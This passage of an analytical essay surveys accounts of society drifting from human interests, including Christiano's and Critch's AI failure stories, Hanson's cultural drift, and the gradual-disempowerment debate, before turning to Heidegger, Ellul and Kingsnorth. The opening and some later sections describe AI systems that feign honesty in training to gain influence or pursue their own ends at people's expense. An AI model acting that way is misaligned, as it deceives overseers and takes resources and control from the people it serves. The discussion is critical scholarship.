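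Christiano also worries about selection for influence. Organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth tend to expand their influence, and they can come to dominate the system they belong to unless something holds them back. An AI system that sought influence would have reason to perform well in training, because developers deploy the systems that perform well. Choosing systems that seem honest would not solve this, because seeming honest would then be the best way to gain influence. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence this way. If it did not, he expects the failure to be sudden, perhaps a cascade of breakdowns set off by a war or a natural disaster.

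Andrew Critch puts less weight on the goals of any particular system. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is about processes that tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Sometimes it is easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

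Critch's main story concerns companies that adopt AI to manage their staff. Those that automate make deals faster, so the others have to follow, and eventually the automated companies trade mostly with one another. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they are doing any harm. In the end they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. In one variation, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks keep up with the new companies and regulators demand detailed reports. Both end the same way because competitive pressure keeps replacing slow production methods with faster ones. Critch concludes that making each AI system safe is valuable but probably not enough, and that societies also need to reduce this pressure.

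Competition alone might not lead to Critch's ending. A fully automated company whose AI served its owners could trade just as quickly as any other, then spend the profits on what the owners wanted. If most companies were like this, at least their owners would have the means to protect farmland and water. Critch's ending therefore seems to require a further condition, such as AI systems that serve nobody's interests, or damage of the kind in the ten-company model, where each owner gains by doing harm that falls mostly on others. In the second case, governments could in principle ban the harmful activity, so the outcome depends largely on whether Critch is right that countries with looser rules would draw business away from stricter ones.

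Similar ideas circulate among writers on the "metacrisis", who hold that ecological, political and technological crises have common roots. According to a blog summary of Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, Daniel Schmachtenberger and the Game B community have taken up the idea of multipolar traps since the essay appeared. Game B is a loose network of people looking for a less competitive form of society.

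### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson sees the wealth and safety of Alexander's dream time as a cause of decline. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultural evolution is humanity's "superpower". People copy each other's behaviour, and groups whose habits help them survive and grow replace groups whose habits don't. This works much faster than genetic evolution, because a person inherits genes from only two parents but can copy behaviour from anyone. Hanson thinks cultural evolution has stopped working for shared values, which now drift.

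He compares the process to driving. A driver who goes slowly on a straight road with a clear view will stay on it, but one who goes too fast on a winding road will crash. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he also pictures each culture as a point in a space of possible ways of life, only some of which are workable. Whether any cultures stay in the workable region depends on how many there are, how much they suffer for leaving it, how fast the region moves and how much they drift on their own. Hanson thinks all four conditions were favourable three centuries ago and have all worsened since.

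| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | One or two hundred national cultures, with elites who share a single global one |
| Selection pressure | Frequent war, famine and pandemics | Mainly differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have an effect |
| Change in surroundings | World population doubles about every thousand years | World economy doubles in less than twenty years |
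| Internal drift | Villagers try to live as their parents did | People admire activists who change norms |

A simple calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose that conditions change and each culture has a one in a thousand chance of already having a custom that suits the new conditions. Among 100,000 cultures, about 100 will have one, and the rest can copy them or give way to them. Among 200 cultures, there is only an 18% chance that even one will have it. With a single world culture, the chance is 0.1%. But the calculation assumes that cultures guess blindly and independently. A large modern society can also study a problem, run trials and change its laws, which might make up for some of the lost variety.

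This pessimism largely does not apply to technology and business. A company can try a new production method without asking the rest of society, and it will lose money and stop if the method fails. Norms about marriage, childhood or medicine are different because people pressure anyone who departs from them. Hanson's example is organ donation, which he says only Iran allows, presumably meaning paid donation. If paying donors were a good idea, no individual elsewhere could show this by trying it, and the idea could spread only if Iran did so well that other countries copied it.

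Hanson supports the distinction with two analogies. Features that all members of a species must share can evolve only through competition between species, and he says that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats with many small species, such as coral reefs and rainforests, than from large uniform ones. He also says that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few large ones. His interviewer objected that ideas cross between cultures much more easily than genes cross between species. A finance department may have more in common with another company's finance department than with its own company's engineers. Hanson accepted this and replied that each behaviour has its own scale, which may be a family, a firm, a nation or the whole world. He worries about the behaviours for which people tolerate no variation within a nation or within the whole world.

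That is a reasonable answer, but it narrows his claim. Countries still differ a great deal in religion, family law and gun ownership, so some selection is still possible in those areas. His account of the past is also rough. It requires that village cultures with bad customs failed often enough, and because of those customs, for selection to outweigh everything else that changed village cultures. How often this happened is hard to know.

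### Falling fertility

Hanson's clearest case is the birth rate. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women were having 2.3 children each on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself, and South Korea was at 0.75 in 2024. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which Hanson's interviewer wrote after their conversation, cites UN projections that world population will peak around 2080 and then slowly decline.

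Hanson considers low fertility a failure of adaptation almost by definition, since a culture whose members do not replace themselves will shrink unless it keeps winning converts. He first became alarmed because standard models of economic growth imply that innovation stops if the population keeps falling. When he looked for causes, he found about half a dozen cultural trends that all reduced fertility, and asking why so many had the same effect led him to the wider theory.

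In a simplified version of the argument about innovation, the number of new ideas each year is proportional to the number of people. If the population falls by 1% a year forever, all future ideas add up to only about a hundred years' worth at today's rate. Hanson relies on a paper by the economist Charles Jones, but Jones warned that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think that scientific institutions and formal education have made progress much less dependent on population size. Hanson's response, that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics, does not address the point about institutions.

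He does accept that cheap enough human-level AI could keep innovation going in place of the missing people, but he doubts it will arrive in the 50 to 100 years before he expects innovation to dry up. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls this quite pessimistic given recent progress, and it is a strong assumption to make about a technology that is changing so fast.

Hanson predicts that small, insular and fertile religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) will come to dominate the world in a few centuries. He says that they have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group of a million people would number about 8 billion after 260 years. But the prediction also depends on enough of the children staying in the group. Alexander's essay discusses the Quiverfull movement, American Christians who aim for very large families. They calculated that with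 eight children each they could grow from 2% of the population to half in three generations, but acknowledged that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. With that many leaving, a couple with eight children would add only 1.6 members to the next generation, fewer than the two parents. The Amish and Haredim must be retaining far more of their children to have doubled so quickly, but they have done so as small minorities in societies run by others.

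The theory also relies heavily on the example of fertility. Hanson mentions others, including mental illness, drug addiction, overcomplicated laws and excessive spending on education and medicine, but he describes drift as "most plausible" for fertility and only believable for the rest. He argues that a broken process of selection should produce many different faults, so anyone who accepts the explanation for fertility should expect more of them. That follows only if drift is the right explanation. Half a dozen trends that all point the same way do not look like random drift, and may have a common cause, such as wealth, contraception or better opportunities for women. Hanson allows that some drift is predictable, because farming societies disciplined people into hard work and large families, and rich societies are now returning to the habits of foragers. This may be true, but a theory that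 covers both random and predictable change is harder to test.

### Whether adaptive customs are good ones

According to Hanson, the slide towards forager habits is bringing more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, dominance and religion. Many people would call most of this progress. In biology, "adaptive" means only that a trait helps its carriers survive and reproduce. Alexander illustrates this with wasps that lay their eggs inside caterpillars, which their young then eat alive. He argues that even if a society in which women could do nothing except raise children were the most competitive kind, that would not be a reason to want one.

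Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages die out, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to exist. This shows that survival matters to people with long-term aims, but not that whatever survives is worth having. People can also pass on ideas to those who are not their descendants. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* is sympathetic to Hanson but finds something circular in his position. People want to protect what is precious in their culture from natural selection, but on Hanson's account resisting selection endangers the culture.

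The same article describes an initial reaction of "wait that doesn't sound so bad". The Amish way of life seems decent enough, and by some counts about 10% of Americans descend from the Puritans of the Mayflower, another insular group with large families. Hanson expects that the search for truth, one of the values he holds sacred, would probably not survive the transition. The article gives two reasons to doubt this. Knowing the truth is useful, and monasteries have preserved learning through bad times before.

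In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson projects decline rather than extinction. Fertile minorities would inherit the world, grow rich and peaceful, form another monoculture and start drifting again. Civilisation would rise and fall repeatedly, which could waste much human potential without ending it.

He admits he has no attractive solution. Splitting the world into many insular groups would restore variety, but it would slow innovation and be hard to enforce. More poverty, war and disease would restore selection, but would obviously do terrible harm. He has also suggested letting markets run more of what custom now governs, including parts of family life and education, which would horrify many people. These ideas conflict with Alexander's, because a world authority strong enough to end arms races would leave even less room for independent cultures, and having many rival cultures would create more opportunities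 for arms races.

### What would tell the two diagnoses apart

Both diagnoses could be true of different things, since a clothing company may face too much selection while its workers' marriage customs face too little. But they predict different things about any particular value that people are losing. If a multipolar trap is responsible, those who give the value up should gain on those who keep it, and most people should say they would keep it if others did too. The loss should also be fastest where competition is fiercest. If drift is responsible, those who give the value up should gain no lasting advantage and may fall behind. The loss should be fastest in rich and secure places, and many people should no longer care about the value at all.

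Low fertility is a good test because either diagnosis could explain it. Alexander describes a "two-income trap", in which families compete for houses near good schools until both parents have to work, although no family ends up with a better house than before. Parents in this trap might well have fewer children than they want. On Hanson's account, people's wants have changed because they copy high-status people who marry late and have small families.

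The most useful test would be to track births where competition eases, for instance in a city that builds plenty of housing or gives out school places by lottery. If couples then have the larger families they said they wanted, competition was holding them back. If births don't change, and young adults say they want one child or none, Hanson's explanation looks better. Researchers would have to wait until children raised under the new arrangements are adults, though, because people who have spent years competing may have learned to want fewer children.

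## The view that AI removes institutions' reasons to serve people

The workers on Alexander's coffee plantation could hold out for decent pay only because the owners needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about whole societies. It argues that markets, governments and cultures have served people fairly well because none of them could run without people, and that AI may change this. As AI replaced human participation step by step, people would lose influence, which the paper calls gradual disempowerment. This would not require a sudden takeover or an AI system that wanted power.

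### Two kinds of control

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions broadly give people what they want, without claiming that they do so completely or fairly. People keep institutions in line partly by explicit means, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly implicitly, by being needed. A government or company that depends on human work has to keep enough people healthy, trained and willing to turn up. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

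The American economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply coffee because they want to earn a living, and their customers can pay for it mainly because they too do useful work.

If AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply, both kinds of control would weaken. Strikers would have little leverage over an employer who could replace them with software, and people without wages would have less to spend. AI would also be better than people at pursuing whatever an institution rewards, so an institution that already rewards something harmful would produce more of it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move into other work. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know what to calculate. The argument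 depends on a forecast that AI will eventually do that part too, across nearly all kinds of work.

As in Christiano's and Critch's stories, competition displaces people, and AI has advantages in cost as well as speed. A skilled worker takes years to train, while an AI system can be copied for the cost of the computing power. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their staff, but have few such obligations for software. Expecting this change can also hasten it, since students and firms have less reason to invest in skills they think machines will soon have.

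### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are rich, but most activity serves purposes that are not theirs | People cannot afford land, energy or other necessities |
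| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture made mostly by AI | AI systems spread ideas that harm people, who can neither follow nor resist them |
| State | Services are good and elections continue, but votes change little | The state treats citizens as a nuisance or a threat, under laws they cannot understand |

The worst economic danger comes from competition for scarce resources. If AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, necessities could become unaffordable even while entertainment was almost free.

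The argument about culture depends on selection between groups, which Hanson thinks has already weakened. Ideas can spread by exploiting human weaknesses, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this limit much further, because an ideology that AI systems could write, spread and act on would no longer need human followers.

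Proponents of this view cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a small early example of machines spreading culture. In 2023 the chatbot sometimes adopted an unstable and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and all this text went into the training data of later AI models. People have since used a few lines of prompting to bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney may have spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, but it also spread because people found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that culture can spread without a human audience.

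Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police can refuse. A government with tax income from AI companies and automated weapons and surveillance would need much less cooperation from its people. The closest existing comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and can often ignore their citizens. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the same comparison under the name "the intelligence curse".

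Norway is a partial counterexample. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) describes it as a mineral-rich democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so it suggests that good institutions can survive a large income that does not depend on taxpayers. But it still needs its citizens to work, so it does not show what would happen if the state had no use for their labour.

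### Richer, with a smaller share

People's income could grow even as their share of the economy's total income shrinks. This would happen if, for example, they started with 60% of the total and their income grew by 3% a year while the rest grew by 30%.

| Year | Human income | Other income | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 70 | 149 | 32% |
| 10 | 81 | 551 | 13% |
| 20 | 108 | 7,602 | 1.4% |

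After ten years people are about a third richer but receive only 13% of total income. Whether this is a loss depends partly on what they want to buy. If the growing economy can produce as many films or medicines as anyone wants, people with a smaller share of income won't necessarily get fewer of them.

Land is different because there is a fixed amount of it. Suppose people and whoever receives the other income each spend a tenth of their income on renting land. People rent 60% of the land at the start but only 13% after ten years, although they are richer by then. To keep renting 60%, they would have to pay about 83 a year, slightly more than their whole income. Political influence may work the same way if lobbyists can buy it. Kulveit and colleagues consider even comfortable relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because people would no longer decide what most of the economy was for.

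But the table doesn't show who receives the rest of the income. The 60% in Kulveit and colleagues' figures is labour's share, and most of the remainder also goes to people, as profit, rent and interest. If people still owned all the machines, the human share would be 100% in every row, and the table would show workers falling behind owners, which would be a serious but different problem.

### How one failure could worsen another

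Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can spread harm to one another as easily as they can keep one another in check. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. AI companies already have reason to oppose rules that would cut their profits, and larger profits would give them more to spend on doing so.

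Attempts to repair one institution can put more strain on another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on its payments even though it no longer needs their taxes. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would make this power less dangerous but leave government more exposed to whatever ideas AI was spreading.

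Two papers from 2026 develop this part of the argument. *Memetic Capture* argues that the trouble starts in culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and damaged trust in institutions, but cites only a 2014 work for this, which is weak support for such a strong claim. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* imagines a world around 2049 in which elections still take place but representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend. In this scenario, governments respond to one visible emergency after another and never deal with the slow loss of human influence. The scenario is speculative, but the weakness it describes is familiar from existing governments.

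The links could also work in people's favour. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising after researchers and campaigners changed public opinion. If institutions start out fairly well aligned, as Kulveit and colleagues say, they might keep correcting one another. Kulveit and colleagues expect otherwise because they think AI would weaken people's position in all three areas at once, which might leave no well-aligned institution to correct the others. That is plausible if people have lost most of their economic importance, but much less so in the early stages.

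### Whether ownership would protect people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would still have income. People who own capital could have AI invest it. Competition would not force them to give up their capital, since even an unsupervised AI system can earn money for its owner. If AI systems did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and distribute the revenue to people. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality among people, with a small group of owners, executives and officials in control.

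In a comment on the critique, Kulveit answered that it is hard to keep a share of an economy while technology is transforming it. England's landed aristocracy owned most of the important assets before the Industrial Revolution, but still lost ground to industrial entrepreneurs. Property rights and taxes also depend on a state to enforce them. They already do today, as the critic pointed out, but a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, whereas somebody living entirely on investments has nothing to fall back on.

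The critic also suggests that governments could give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the interest. This would provide an income without annual handouts, but it might not preserve the recipients' share of the economy. If they spent all their returns while richer owners reinvested theirs, only the richer owners' holdings would grow.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which income moves from labour to capital, with households, the state or foreigners owning the machines. In the simulation, governments that taxed enough stayed solvent whoever the owners were, and could build up a public investment fund. A government that promised everyone an income from too narrow a tax base ran into explosive debt. The right policy also depended on where the owners lived, so the United States, where they live, needed almost the opposite policy from Britain, which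 would be paying owners abroad. The simulation suggests that supporting people without wages is affordable under some conditions, but it cannot show that a government that didn't need its citizens would keep supporting them.

For this reason, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) calls for governments to tax AI use now, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. The timing makes sense, but a later government could repeal the tax. An independent fund with millions of beneficiaries might be harder to abolish.

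The danger is greater if AI systems pursue ends of their own. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that does not care about people. As the AI comes to depend on people less, it gains less from trading with them, and eventually gains nothing. In the model, people are safe only while the AI would lose more by doing without them and fighting them than by leaving them the resources they need. If people needed 5% of all resources, and the AI would lose 1% by doing without them and 2% in a conflict, it would have no selfish reason to leave them enough. Economic growth does not solve this, because such an AI has no reason to give people even a small part of a vast economy. The result does not apply to AI that does care about people.

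### Votes, laws and AI advisers

People might also keep control through the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers treating AI agents somewhat like companies, responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit doubts that this formal power will remain real power. Medieval kings had a real say in what their customs collectors collected. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, descends from those collectors, but the King no longer has that say, even though the government still does many things in his name.

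A reader of the exchange objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's supporters fought and beheaded Charles I, and James II's opponents drove him out, so the history looks more like a violent AI takeover. This is a fair objection, because the British monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not that people with power lose it without noticing.

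Laws could become hard to use even if nobody repealed them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns of "legal disempowerment", in which AI agents and the legal system change each other until people can no longer understand the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that AI could represent people in lawmaking that affects them but is beyond their ability to handle. It also argues that commitments to keep people involved in important decisions will need legal force, because competition will push institutions to replace people.

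The critic thinks people would not give up control by mistake if everyone had a truthful and capable AI adviser. The leaders of a few countries and companies would learn that they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which made cooperation possible in the ten-company model. The critic adds that handing over decisions is not always bad, since people can be selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves.

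In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit questions whether an AI adviser would be on your side. The most capable AI will probably come from a large company or a government, and weaker AI systems will already have changed how that institution works. He argued in the comment exchange that if a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country is on the way to dictatorship. Lawmakers could instead require the AI to obey laws that they can still change and courts can still enforce, but they would have to do this before the AI is running much of the government.

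The critic's rough guess is that a world where AI is aligned but everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic also constructs a version of this scenario that seemed more convincing than expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers who prefer flattery to unwelcome truths. The AI systems don't seek power, but they use more than 99% of the resources they manage for purposes nobody values. Anyone who wants to compete has to use them, and most people adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable. AI is only partly aligned in this version, and the critic doubts that this could last for years while millions of AI systems were working on the problem.

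### Whether people would resist

A gradual change should give people time to react, and the critic expects them to understand the problem much better once it has begun. Kulveit's essay describes a pattern in such replies. People answer the economic argument by saying the state will redistribute income. When he points out that the state may stop caring, they turn to democratic values, and when he questions whether those will last, they return to economic or political solutions. He accepts that each reply is reasonable alone, but says each relies on another institution that AI is also weakening. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes one sound institution will save the rest, but it is less persuasive against someone who expects several partly damaged institutions to keep limiting one another.

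Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues leaves out social conflict. It includes feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that might slow or reverse the trend, such as protest movements, opposing political coalitions and people's dislike of being pushed. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door while people decide whether to go through it. Countries might adopt AI at very different speeds, and some might turn back.

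This criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and argue that AI surveillance could suppress it. They also propose taxes on AI income, limits on AI ownership and faster democratic processes, though they expect rules that hold back AI to be mostly stopgaps. But surveillance powerful enough to end protest would probably arrive late, after many people had seen their jobs threatened while governments still needed them. Resistance before then could change the outcome, for better or worse. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people bring about because they expect transformative AI, and thinks it could be as disruptive as the technology itself.

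### What labour statistics can show

Labour's share of American GDP has long been stable at around 60%, which is evidence against the idea that automation in general pushes people out of the economy. This is weaker evidence about AI if AI can do the jobs that people used to move into. A falling labour share would not by itself show that workers were worse off either. If it fell from 60% to 50% while output per worker rose by 30%, the average wage would still rise by about 8%. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that labour's share in all twelve industrialised economies it studied is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered the share could make workers better off. This result assumes competitive markets, and would not apply if the share fell because powerful companies held down pay. The paper also warns of political dangers if workers own little of the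 capital.

Rising wages would be weak evidence that people are safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a while as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. While wages were rising, workers might reasonably conclude that AI was good for them.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure influence as well as income. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what proportion of major company decisions AI makes. For culture and politics, they suggest measuring how much popular content comes from AI and how complicated laws are becoming. None of this is straightforward, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that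 researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

The early stages of AI replacing human workers also might not show up in employment figures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the human member of such a team simply approves what the AI suggests, the company will still pay a wage and the job will still appear in official statistics.

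## The view that technological society treats people and nature as material

An employee who approves a machine's suggestions all day still has a job and a wage, but may feel like part of the machine. Several critics of technology take that feeling seriously, arguing that people in technological societies have come to see everything, including one another, as material for efficient use. If these critics are right, better targets, fairer ownership and gentler competition would not fix the main problem.

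A care worker might have two hours to get eight care home residents washed, dressed and down to breakfast, or fifteen minutes each. One of them, a retired tailor, can still do up his own buttons, but it takes him ten minutes, so she does them for him in one. Nobody is cruel to him, and the home passes its inspections.

The explanations discussed so far would attribute the problem to the home's targets or to competition from cheaper homes. Suppose the manager tries an obvious remedy and measures residents' independence as well as their punctuality. The tailor now gets his ten minutes, because buttoning raises the home's independence score. He is probably better off, and he may not care why. But the home still treats him as a source of results, and it would replace the buttoning with squeezing a rubber ball if that raised the score faster.

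### Heidegger on seeing the world as stock

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), accepts as correct the ordinary view that technology is a means to human ends, but thinks it misses what is distinctive about modern technology.

1. To make something, people have to understand what it is. A silversmith making a chalice for a religious rite considers the silver, the shape and the rite together. Heidegger calls this "revealing", because it brings into view something that was not there before. Technology is therefore a way of understanding things as well as a set of tools.
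2. Modern technology involves a different understanding from the older crafts. Its users demand that nature supply energy that they can extract and store. The sails of an old windmill turned when the wind blew and stored nothing, whereas a mining company sees a tract of land as a deposit of coal.
3. People who see things this way see stock, on call for some further use. An airliner on a runway is transport capacity, ready for take-off. The English translation calls such stock "standing-reserve".
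4. They come close to seeing people in the same way. Heidegger cites the phrase "human resources" and talk of the supply of patients for a clinic. People never become mere stock, he adds, because they also do the ordering.
5. Nobody decided to see the world like this. People find themselves already doing it. Heidegger's name for this way of seeing is *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing".
6. Attempts to bring technology under control do not reach the problem, because they treat technology as one more thing to master.

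Heidegger's best-known example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined its banks for hundreds of years and let it remain a river, but a hydroelectric plant makes it a supplier of water pressure for turbines that feed a network of cables. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains that the bridge, unlike the plant, encourages people to contemplate the beauty of the water. Heidegger worries most that people will lose the capacity for this kind of appreciation and no longer be able to see a forest as sacred and not only as a source of wood.

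Heidegger writes that there is "no demonry of technology", and he rejects both pushing on with it blindly and cursing it as the work of the devil. He hopes that people who notice how they are seeing the world will become freer to see it differently. He thinks art might help them, but says nobody can tell whether it will.

The care worker may see that the tailor is a proud man who spent his life making clothes, but seeing this doesn't give her the ten minutes he needs, because she has seven other people to dress. Letting him do his own buttons adds nine minutes to her round. If every resident needed the same extra time, her round would take 72 minutes longer, and the home would have to pay for 60% more of her time each morning. Incentives therefore matter even if Heidegger is right about how people see things.

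Heidegger's distinction between old and new technology is also hard to maintain. Medieval millers dammed streams to store water until they needed it, and slave owners counted human beings as stock long before modern technology. Heidegger could reply that older societies also had other ways of seeing, whereas enframing drives the others out. That is partly a claim about how people now think, and there is plenty of evidence against it. People still walk by rivers for pleasure and sit with dying parents. Heidegger anticipates the point about rivers and grants that the Rhine is still part of the landscape, but only as something for a tour group to inspect on the orders of the "vacation industry". But if he counts every admiring visitor as a consumer, no observation could show that he was wrong.

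The argument also gives little help with practical choices. Heidegger describes releasing atomic energy for destruction and releasing it for peaceful use as the same demand on nature. His argument also treats a dam and a coal-fired power station alike, although they have very different effects on the air. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that people who handle something only as stock tend to overlook whatever else it is. The care home could test this, for example by checking whether staff who work to a timed schedule know less about the residents' lives than staff who don't.

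### Ellul on the one best method

Jacques Ellul, who taught history and sociology at Bordeaux, studied what he called technique. He meant all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have worked out rationally and made as efficient as they can. Machines are only one product of technique, and the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* stresses that technique is different from technology.

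Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, criticises economists who define technical progress as higher output. He points out that surgery, propaganda, sport and even a scientific method of chewing are techniques, and that most of them have little to do with profit. He thought weapons were the most perfected techniques. An economic plan is also a technique, so he did not expect communism to solve the problem. Chiang and Stross, by contrast, trace much of the trouble to companies and the pursuit of revenue.

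Ellul argues that once people have compared two methods, the slower one has to be justified. If a care home finds that staff can dress a resident faster than he can dress himself, "he has always done it himself" no longer counts as a justification. In earlier societies, methods changed slowly enough for custom to absorb them. Now each method builds on the last, and customs cannot keep up. When a method causes problems, people look for another method to solve them, which Ellul compares to digging a new hole to fill an old one. For instance, residents who never dress themselves grow weaker, so the home buys an exercise programme.

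Over time, people lose sight of what the methods were for. Ellul writes that "the proliferation of means brings about the disappearance of the ends". Technicians who notice this look for ends they can calculate, and leave out everything in human life that does not lend itself to mathematics. Schmer-Galunder made much the same complaint about AI alignment some seventy years later. Ellul also calls the humanism of those who want to put humanity back in charge "a pious hope", and says that it is vain to pretend anyone can check or guide the technical world.

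People might not mind being treated as material. Ellul describes a man who comes home from a clean, safe and pointless job and goes to the cinema, where for an hour or two he imagines killing the villain and sleeping with the leading lady. Ellul's translator, John Wilkinson, predicts in his introduction that citizens of such a society will have everything they ever wanted "except, of course, [their] freedom". If the standard is what people want, there would be no misalignment. The complaint that society treats people as material therefore depends on one of the other standards, and it is strongest where people on reflection regret how they have spent their evenings, as many phone users do.

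The main difficulty is that a method is efficient only at producing a particular result from given resources, and somebody has to choose the result. A care home can be efficient at getting people to breakfast or at keeping them content, and these require different morning routines. Ellul would answer that results people can count will prevail over those they cannot. That is plausible, but it is close to Christiano's worry about measurable goals, and it makes incentives part of the explanation again, since inspectors and owners decide which results count. Efficiency in one task can also leave more time for patience in another. A washing machine that saves an hour of laundry could give the tailor time for his buttons and several of his neighbours time for theirs.

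Ellul also writes as if technique were a single agent. He says it has "become autonomous" and has made a world that obeys its own laws. But many people adopt methods, for many different reasons, and they reject some. His last chapter unintentionally provides a test of this. In 1960 the magazine *L'Express* published predictions by American and Russian scientists for the year 2000. They predicted that all food would be synthetic, machines would send knowledge straight to the nervous system, and natural reproduction would be forbidden in favour of artificial insemination from the "highest human types". Ellul took the predictions seriously because of who had made them.

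None of the three forecasts had come true by 2000. Synthetic food and direct learning may have failed because nobody knew how to achieve them. Artificial insemination did work, but people mostly used it to have children they wanted, and no country banned natural conception. The forecasts came from the scientists and appalled Ellul, so their failure does not refute his whole theory, but it does suggest that people's values can still stop a method that works or turn it to a different purpose.

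### Kingsnorth's Machine

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and essayist, takes up these themes in *Against the Machine* (2025). He is a former environmental activist who later became an Orthodox Christian. Charles Carman's review in The New Atlantis, *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, quotes him calling the Machine "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance". He uses the term for both the urge to control the world and the cables, companies, cities and governments this urge has produced. He borrows Ellul's term in calling the official response to Covid-19 "pure technique, all the way down".

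He thinks the Machine leaves people materially rich and spiritually empty. He argues that Christianity once gave Western culture a sacred centre, and that technology, consumerism and ideology have taken its place. Once most people in a society live in cities, he says, the society is locked into a kind of growth that will destroy other ways of living. In a passage from the book quoted by City Journal, he summarises what people lose as "people, place, prayer, and the past".

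Kingsnorth concedes that the Machine is popular and expects no revolution against it. He recommends a life guided by tradition and prayer, in one place, among people one knows. He calls this "reactionary radicalism", a phrase from the sociologist Craig Calhoun. He thinks those who agree with him should withdraw to the margins and slowly build new customs there. He and his wife grow their own food, use a compost toilet and teach their children at home.

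Presumably he would want the tailor to grow old at home, among neighbours who had worn his suits. That is attractive, but someone would have to wash and lift him. In many traditional societies this work has fallen to daughters and daughters-in-law, who had little choice about it. The tailor might also not have reached old age without drugs and operations that no village could produce.

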